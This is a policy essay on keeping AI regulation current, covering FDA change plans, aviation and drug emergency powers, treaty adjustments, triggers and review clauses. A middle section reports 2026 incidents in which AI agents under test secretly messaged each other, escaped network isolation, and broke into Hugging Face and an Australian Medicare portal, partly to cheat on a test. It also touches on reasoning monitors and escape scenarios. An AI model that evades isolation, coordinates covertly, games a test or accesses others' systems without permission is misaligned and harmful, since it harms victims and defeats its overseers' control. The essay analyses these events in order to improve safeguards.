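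Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments should use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. This is probably the best use of a compute threshold, since a slightly outdated filter does less harm than an outdated safety requirement. But the filter still misses a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is required to test it.

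In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, rather than regulating individual models. A developer that shifts its budget from training to longer answers would still be covered if the money spent on longer answers counted as research spending. But someone who downloads a published model and runs it on an enormous amount of hardware might fall outside both kinds of rule.

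### When a repair needs approval

A company can usually patch an AI model in days, but not if the law requires a regulator to approve the change first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem for medical devices, which include some AI software. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of clearance, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions.

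Suppose a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays starts missing cases after a hospital buys new scanners. The developer might retrain it on the new images in two weeks, then wait three months or more for permission to install the update. Meanwhile, the hospital can use the faulty program or do without it. A developer that expects such delays may also save up improvements for one large submission, which delays even simple corrections.

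The rule exists because a program that gets better at reading images from the new scanners may start missing pneumonia in images from the old ones without the company noticing. The FDA lets manufacturers make some changes without a new clearance, generally including those that only strengthen cybersecurity or restore the device to its cleared specification. A return to the previous version can therefore be quick.

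For other changes, Congress gave the FDA the power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer can submit together with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

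The X-ray company could include retraining for new scanners in its plan. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 90% of the pneumonia cases in 2,000 images not used to develop it, and to do no worse than the old version on any scanner already in use. Only a version that passed could be released under the plan, and it could reach the hospital within days. Looking for lung cancer as well would require a new application, because it would change what the device is for.

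The FDA had accepted an early version of this approach in 2020, for software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. The method moves the slow work to a time when nobody is waiting for a repair, but the manufacturer has to foresee the change. This works well for a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A general-purpose model, however, has thousands of uses, and its developer does not foresee many of its faults.

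A law requiring tests before release, like the one Amodei proposes, would have to specify which later changes need a new test. Requiring approval for every change might have stopped, or at least delayed, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but a badly written requirement could also have delayed the update's removal. Regulators could approve certain repairs in advance, such as returning to a version that has already passed, closing an account or removing a tool.

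They could also let developers add restrictions at once and require approval only for loosening them. That would not work for every change, because some restrictions can also cause harm. A filter that blocks questions about drug doses may stop someone planning a poisoning, but it may also keep a parent whose child has swallowed pills from getting help. Retraining is even harder to classify as tightening or loosening, because it can make a model more cautious about one subject and less cautious about another. A workable rule might let the developer install such a patch immediately but require the developer to report it within a few days and withdraw it if later tests show that it did more harm than good.

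### Speed or opposed interests

One way to find the cause of a conflict is to imagine that everyone involved could act overnight. If they would still disagree, speed is not the main problem.

Approving changes in advance would remove most of the delay to the X-ray repair. The hospital, the manufacturer and the FDA all want the program to find pneumonia, and advance approval would largely satisfy all three. An outdated compute threshold is also partly a problem of speed, but reopening the number gives companies just above it a reason to lobby for a higher one. A faster amendment procedure is an improvement only if the people who use it can resist that pressure.

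The conflicts over preemption and voluntary pledges come mostly from opposed interests. Even if Congress could pass an AI law tomorrow, Cruz would still oppose giving Warner's board so much power. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, would still doubt that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of profit. According to Roll Call, he asked the Senate whether it trusted them to "voluntarily regulate themselves".

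In such disputes, delay helps whoever prefers the existing rules. A developer that wants no federal duty benefits from every month that senators spend negotiating, and so does a state that wants to keep its own law. Those who benefit from delay are therefore likely to resist a faster procedure. A better drafting process would also not settle who should bear the burden of a safeguard. That requires a vote, a court ruling or a compromise, such as the Senate draft that offered federal powers over unsafe models in exchange for overriding state laws.

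Many requests to move faster reflect both a need for speed and the developer's own interests. A developer that asks for a quicker way to install safety patches may also hope to use it for new features. The FDA's plans partly guard against this because the manufacturer has to name the changes before it knows which will be profitable.

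## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and which safeguards responded

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. The two best-documented cases are the intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Legislatures responded slowly, and OpenAI was also slow, taking weeks to realise what its agents had done.

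### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. Of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 on the test, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents already had the answer the test asked for, but inferred that the grading software would also check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

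| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
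| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish their own |

OpenAI made a public statement two days after the alert. But its staff had seen the first signs about seven weeks before the alert, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before it.

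Engineers repaired the outage quickly in early July, but they mistook it for a fault in one piece of infrastructure. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which also happened to wipe the agents' messages. Testing resumed because the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

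OpenAI also ran the test without the protections that its customers' models have, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

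The scale became clear only on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, although people had believed it was only one or two. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents described the activity as unethical in their recorded reasoning and declined to take part, so their training may have had some effect, but their refusals did not stop hundreds of others.

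After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Some research was resuming by late August, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause any activity that sets off one of the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than relying on case-by-case judgement, because nobody has to argue for stopping while colleagues are waiting for results. However, OpenAI can change the rule at any time, and the rule doesn't cover activity that the monitors miss.

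No law clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The Next Web reported that the intrusion fell outside the disclosure rules of California's SB 53. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access.

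American politicians had made few changes by early December. The White House Accord, signed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, is voluntary, and Congress had not passed Senator Warner's bill, which would require incident reports.

### The Medicare breach

In June OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, describes how the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

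| Date in 2026 (Australia) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
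| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

More than half of the 97 days leading up to the public announcement had passed by the time OpenAI documented the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and during that time it published its long account of the Hugging Face incident.

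Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it should tell victims even when it has only partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Wanting more facts is an understandable but weak reason for the delay, because a two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start work on the flaw a month earlier, before a malicious hacker could find it too.

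The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and government staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the officials responsible for coordinating a national response. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, an official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". But it also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. Staff initially dealt with the part of the problem they knew how to handle and treated the email as a report of a software flaw, much as OpenAI's engineers had treated the July outage as a technical fault.

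Existing Australian law offered little help. The country's data breach scheme requires an organisation that holds personal information to report serious breaches of it. But the agency didn't know about the breach, and no personal information seems to have leaked. In November, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

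The government had already been planning AI legislation, and the breach strengthened its case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report security incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents by a deadline. But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws would start in 2027, so Australia's response is still incomplete more than five months after the breach.

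Another recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, which would solve much of the problem with existing criminal law. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. However, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. A company that faces prosecution for what it finds in its own records has less reason to search them. The law should therefore treat a company that finds and promptly reports a breach much more leniently than one that conceals it.

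### What the other incidents add

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The known damage in Australia grew too. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the government thought three other systems might be affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

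Other companies have had similar problems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic has reported that its agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major developers.

A few disclosed cases are enough to show that a gap exists. The Medicare breach shows that a developer's agent can break into a foreign government's website and that the government may not hear of it for months. But these cases can't show how often this happens or which gap does the most harm. The two main incidents come from one company within about a month, so they may share a cause in how that company trained its models. Developers also largely choose what to publish, and a developer that never searches its records will have fewer incidents to disclose, so it may look safer. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for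 unauthorised access to government systems and found none, but this is reassuring only if its search was thorough, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Why the safeguards missed these cases

Many safeguards apply only once a company releases a model, but both of these incidents involved agents in internal use. California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use come much too late to warn a victim. This is the easiest gap for companies to close, since they control their own tests. Testers may need to remove a model's filters to learn what it can do without them, but they can still monitor the model and isolate it from other systems. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

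The Medicare breach also crossed a border. Australia had no rule requiring an American developer to report such a breach, and the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September connects only those two governments. Countries have sometimes closed a gap like this quickly. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect a month later. A duty to notify is easier to accept than a limit on what a country may build. An AI version would also need developers to tell their own government promptly, so that the government could warn others.

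Neither incident was severe enough to require the kinds of report that might have helped. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, and SB 53's reporting duty mostly covers far worse harm. Australia's planned standards would require companies to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That would catch problems earlier, but could also cover an agent that deletes the wrong file. A regulator that received thousands of such reports might overlook the important one, as Services Australia briefly overlooked OpenAI's email. A clearer rule would require companies to report when an agent accesses somebody else's computer without authorisation, which would have covered both incidents regardless of the damage.

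Responsibility was also divided, and nobody had the job of comparing what the different companies knew. In mid-July, Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, and some people at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were getting online. OpenAI had also told the supplier of the affected software about a flaw. Even so, OpenAI didn't connect the two events until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The late-May warning had been lost in a similar way inside OpenAI, which has since been writing clearer rules on who must respond to a concern and who can stop a run.

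The developer holds almost all of the evidence. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was valuable, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. Six days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

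METR now wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper, independent investigation. A law would make this more reliable. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can demand records after a plane crash even if the airline doesn't want an investigation.

### The coordination gap

In March 2026, before either incident, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers had planned too little for this kind of failure. Mengesha observes that safety frameworks concentrate on prevention, such as tests before release and conditions for withholding a model. They include little guidance on how a company, its suppliers and governments should respond together when prevention fails, which will sometimes happen even if prevention works 99% of the time.

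He explains the gap as a collective action problem. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby or slows its own development pays the whole cost, while everyone who might be harmed shares the benefit. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a published plan limits what they can do later and weakens their position in negotiations. The people in charge may therefore speak to each other for the first time during a crisis, without knowing what the others intend to do.

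The incidents support much of this argument. OpenAI had an internal plan for AI safety incidents, but it still lacked a suitable contact in the Australian government, and Hugging Face did not know which developers to call. However, the longest delay in both cases came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and better coordination with outsiders would have done less to shorten that delay.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

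1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios. One might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan in a standard format. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
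3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be public, while only the authority and relevant organisations would see the plans. Suppose the panel had included a scenario in which an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's system. OpenAI might have planned to warn the victim after identifying it, and Hugging Face to warn the agent's developer after identifying it. Each plan looks sensible alone, but by comparing them the authority could see that each company might be waiting for information the other has, and that they need a shared contact point.

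The Medicare dates suggest roughly how much time a registry might save. After OpenAI documented the breach, the news took 38 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A plan that named the right contact and set a one-day deadline could have removed most of that delay, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

### Who would run the registry, and would companies be honest?

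A national cyber security agency could run a registry, since it already handles confidential reports. But companies might not describe their weaknesses to an agency that could use the information to punish them. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, not the aviation regulator, collect confidential safety reports from pilots and others. An AI safety institute could do the same for AI if it did not also impose fines. That might be difficult in Australia, where the AI Safety Institute is to assess models that the new regulator can act on.

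A national registry would also leave out many foreign victims. Mengesha thinks a global one is unrealistic because rival governments don't trust each other enough. He suggests starting with registries for single countries, groups of developers or pairs of friendly countries, and making their procedures compatible so they can connect later. An American and an Australian registry could have helped with Medicare, but this approach does little for a victim in a country that has no registry or no agreement with the developer's government.

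Mengesha would encourage honest plans by rewarding good ones with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act when their stated condition occurred. Lighter regulation is a risky reward because a company could earn it with an impressive plan that nobody has tested. A company could protect its deposit by choosing a condition that is unlikely to occur, just as a developer can avoid a fine under SB 53 by promising little. The company may also be the only one that knows whether the condition has occurred. The panel would have to set minimum conditions, and auditors would need access to the company's records.

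Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out. He argues that starting with an imperfect registry is still better than waiting for a perfect one, particularly because institutions need practice. He is probably right if participants treat the plans as something to test. His argument is less convincing if legislators conclude from a filed plan that the problem is under control, a danger he also recognises.

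No panel is likely to have predicted the Hugging Face incident in detail, with hundreds of agents working together to cheat on a test. The Australian review found that well-tested procedures can still fail when an event doesn't look like the ones they were designed for. Plans are more likely to fit an unexpected event if they start from effects instead of causes. "One of our systems has entered somebody else's without permission" describes both incidents. Whether the agent was cheating, following a criminal's orders or doing research on medical spending, the company first needs to stop it, preserve the records and call the owner of the other system.

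Such a plan does not help with slow or scattered harm. Mengesha mentions psychological harm to vulnerable people who talk to a model for months, where there may be no single moment when anyone should activate the plan.

He says a minimal registry would need only a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular exercises. The exercises may be the most useful part, because they test whether a plan works, however well it is written. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. A practice message sent at that hour, before any breach, would have shown that nobody was watching the inbox.

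## Rules designed to be updated

A legislature can't pass a new statute after every incident, the way an organisation can rewrite its emergency plan after every drill. But it can build parts that can change quickly into a slow-changing law. For example, it can state a duty in general words, let an agency fill in the details, or give the law an expiry date. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and air pollution have used these methods for decades, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

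### Specific rules and general standards

A law may stay useful for longer if its wording is general. A specific rule might forbid a company from releasing a model until an outside laboratory has run a named test, while a general standard might require only reasonable care before a release. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards.

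A rule therefore costs more to write. A standard costs more to use, because lawyers have to predict what a court will think and the court has to work out the answer in each case. Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, N the number of cases it will ever apply to, and r and s the cost of handling one case under the rule and under the standard. The rule is cheaper when

N × (s − r) > W

This favours rules for common situations and standards for rare ones. It also assumes that the rule stays useful. Suppose instead that there is a chance q each year that the rule becomes obsolete, and that an obsolete rule does damage D before lawmakers replace it. Keeping the rule current then costs q × (W + D) in an average year. With n cases a year, the rule is worth that cost when

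n × (s − r) > q × (W + D)

Suppose a case costs $20,000 under the rule and $100,000 under the standard, and an obsolete rule causes $10 million in damage a year. An ordinary procedure takes two years to replace the rule and costs $10 million, while a quick one takes a month and costs $2 million.

| Subject and procedure | Chance of obsolescence per year (q) | Cost of rewriting (W) | Damage meanwhile (D) | Cases a year that justify a rule |
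|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-changing, ordinary | 5% | $10 million | $20 million | 19 |
| Fast-changing, ordinary | 50% | $10 million | $20 million | 188 |
| Fast-changing, quick | 50% | $2 million | $0.8 million | 18 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a quick procedure makes a specific rule on a fast-changing subject about as economical as an ordinary rule on a slow-changing one. Without such a procedure, a general standard would probably be cheaper for frontier AI, because its few developers release far fewer than 188 major models a year.

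The law professor Gregory Dickinson prefers general law for other reasons. He argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators can't know how a new technology will develop, and that the companies they consult will shape a specific law to suit themselves. Lobbyists supplied some of the language in California's 2018 privacy law, for instance, and large companies could afford to comply with it more easily than small ones. He wants courts to apply the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract to AI, and wants new technology to be legal until it demonstrably causes harm.

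His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress wrote it in 1986 with hackers in mind, and ten years later extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The law punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once every office had computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three.

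This is good evidence that a law can outlive its purpose, but weaker evidence for writing laws in general terms, because the trouble came from a vague phrase that Congress had extended to a much wider field. Lower courts disagreed about the phrase's meaning for many years before the Supreme Court settled it.

Others who distrust central regulation also doubt that courts can replace it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most injury lawsuits end in dismissal or a settlement, so they set no precedent for other courts. Only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. Judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would also write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

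The more serious objection to relying on courts is that some harm can't be undone. A court can order compensation when a chatbot defames someone, but if a model helps somebody release an engineered virus, a judgment can't help the people who died, and the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. Somebody has to set requirements for that danger in advance. A legislature can combine the two approaches by imposing a general duty of care for unlisted dangers and specific duties for the few known to be catastrophic. It then needs a way to keep the specific duties current.

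### Emergency powers in aviation and drug control

Legislators often let an agency set specific duties, but those duties can still be slow to change. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how US agencies have come to avoid making rules, because each one requires economic analysis, public consultation and preparation for lawsuits. Agencies can move faster where Congress has given them a separate procedure for urgent cases.

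The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and expects other products of the same design to have it too. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without doing what the directive requires. The FAA normally publishes a proposal first and gives the public several weeks to comment. In an emergency, it can skip this step and send the directive straight to owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it.

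On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel until their airlines inspected them. The first ones returned to service three weeks later, after the FAA approved the inspection instructions. The FAA could ground the aircraft without a new law because Congress had given it that power long before.

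A quick directive can still require the wrong thing. Nine days after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual but left in place the software that had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

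In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly remedies such mistakes by investigating accidents and recommending changes. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, explain that Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics had accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice. FAA staff may help with an investigation, but they can't take part when the board decides on the cause, because an agency that approved a design has a reason to blame something else. Authorities have carried out more than 80% of the board's recommendations.

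An AI regulator with similar powers could order every company using a certain model to switch off a faulty tool, but it would first need to know who those companies were. The FAA has a register of aircraft and their owners, whereas nobody has a complete list of the products built on a given model, and no list could include everyone who has downloaded the model.

Since 1984 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has had emergency power to control a new drug temporarily if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. Permanent control requires a scientific and medical evaluation by the health department and can take years. Before issuing a temporary order, the DEA has to publish its intention, notify the health department and wait at least 30 days. The order lasts two years, and the agency can extend it by up to one more year while it works on permanent control.

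Manufacturers can respond by altering the molecule slightly to make a drug that isn't on the list. Congress had tried to prevent this in 1986 with a general standard that bans drugs "substantially similar" to the most strictly controlled ones if they are meant for human consumption. But prosecutors have to prove the similarity, often against testimony from the defendant's own chemist, so each case is expensive, as one would expect from Kaplow's comparison.

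In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a class of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl. Researchers objected that the ban covered untested substances, some of which might be harmless or even useful as medicines. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The temporary order gave legislators time to write a lasting law, but it also left an emergency measure in force for more than seven years.

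An AI law could combine features of both powers. Suppose investigators discover that a common way of connecting agents to email lets strangers take control of the agents. The regulator could publish its evidence and order developers to disable the connection for 60 days. It could extend the order only if an independent body confirmed the danger. If the order named a single product, developers could easily evade it by releasing a renamed version, but an order covering all email tools would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

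### A treaty with two speeds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can adjust the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying the change, but they need an amendment to add new chemicals.

Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. A government can then propose an adjustment, which it must circulate six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. An amendment, however, binds only the countries that ratify it.

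The parties used both procedures at their meeting in London in June 1990. An adjustment replaced the original 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a complete phase-out in developed countries by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. An amendment adding other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, took effect in August 1992, but only for the countries that had ratified it by then. An amendment can take much longer to bind an individual country. The parties agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

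Governments were probably willing to give up their veto over adjustments because the power to adjust is narrow. They had already agreed to control each chemical, so later votes could change only the amount and the timing. Substitutes were also becoming available, and a government that strongly disagreed could leave the treaty with notice. But because its scope is so narrow, the fast procedure can't deal with a danger that the original negotiators left out.

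A treaty on AI could use adjustments to change details such as the deadline for reporting an incident or the tests that laboratories run. Extending the treaty to a new subject, such as models that companies use only internally, would require an amendment. Governments would still have to agree on the first version and trust each other's measurements.

Checking compliance with AI rules would be harder than checking compliance with the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Both groups used air samples, which they could collect without the factories' permission. Outsiders can't detect a dangerous new ability in an unreleased AI model this way.

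### Triggers and the quality of the signal

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. Karnofsky argued for using triggers in AI in his 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still accept an if-then commitment, because it requires little until that ability appears. The commitment also gives the developer a reason to prepare the safeguard beforehand.

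Most developers' safety frameworks now contain commitments of this kind, and California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe theirs. The company usually runs the test, interprets the result and takes the action itself, so a trigger can lead to action within hours, but the process can also fail at each step. In its 2026 revisions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and twice redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which changed both parts of its commitments. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, which followed the Hugging Face intrusion, is more precise.

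Even an honest company will struggle to act on an inaccurate test. Suppose 5 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about 70% of the alarms will be false. If each alarm means a six-month delay, managers will soon want to change the test.

They could require a second, independent test before taking drastic action. If it is as accurate as the first, about 77% of the models that fail both tests will be dangerous. However, nearly two of the five dangerous models will escape, up from one with a single test. It would be sensible to respond to the first failed test with milder measures, such as closer monitoring and a short delay, and to take the drastic action only after the second. This works less well if a shared weakness makes both tests miss the same model,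 as when a model recognises that it is being tested.

Banking law shows what can happen when a trigger has legal force but measures the wrong thing. Since 1991, US regulators have had to act more strictly as a bank's capital falls through fixed levels. Below the lowest level, they normally have 90 days to close the bank or take control of it. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that these triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because capital often falls only after a bank is in trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its reported capital was still in the highest category because that figure left out large losses on bonds the bank had not sold.

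A capital ratio is much easier to define than a model's ability to help with a weapon. AI triggers are therefore likely to be most reliable when they rely on events, such as an agent entering another organisation's computer without permission, because events are easier to recognise than abilities. But some harm may already have happened by the time an event occurs. Tests of ability give earlier warning but more false alarms, so a set of triggers needs both events and tests.

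### Review dates and expiry dates

Legislators can also use a date as the signal. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a law by a set date, and the law stays in force in the meantime. A sunset clause makes the law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

American presidents and Congress have often told agencies to review their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for programmes that practised what they call planned adaptation, which requires both a commitment in advance to reconsider a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that decision. They examined 32 initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and only five qualified. These dealt with air pollution, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on the market, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards.

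They rejected more than half of the 32 initiatives because they couldn't confirm that the initiative had taken place and had changed rules of any substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other programmes changed rules without studying their effects, and some studied the effects without changing the rules. The road safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

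The survey was informal and covered one country, so the count of five is only a rough measure of how rare planned adaptation is. But the small number is more striking because the researchers were looking for successes and asked officials and lawyers to suggest them.

The air pollution programme was the most developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. The EPA often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. Still, the reviews led it to tighten some standards and relax others. Its standard for airborne particles once covered all sizes. As studies showed that small particles did the most harm, the agency narrowed the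 standard to particles below 10 micrometres and later added limits for those below 2.5.

Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews of the particle standard. McCray and colleagues think this is an important advantage of planned revision, because few people will fund research on a question that officials regard as closed. Similarly, for AI, a fixed date for deciding whether a test of biological weapons risk is good enough would give laboratories a reason to develop a better one before then.

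Congress or other outsiders imposed such a system on each of the agencies, none of which had asked for it. Agencies have limited budgets and may look weak if they change their minds, and companies often prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. Reopening a rule can also revive the dispute that produced it. Even so, interest has spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) records a conference with sessions on self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

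A review clause is weak if it requires only a report, like the yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs changing, but doesn't require it to propose a change. A stronger clause would require a public decision, with reasons, by a set date and let people sue if the decision was late. The EPA's record suggests that lawsuits may be necessary.

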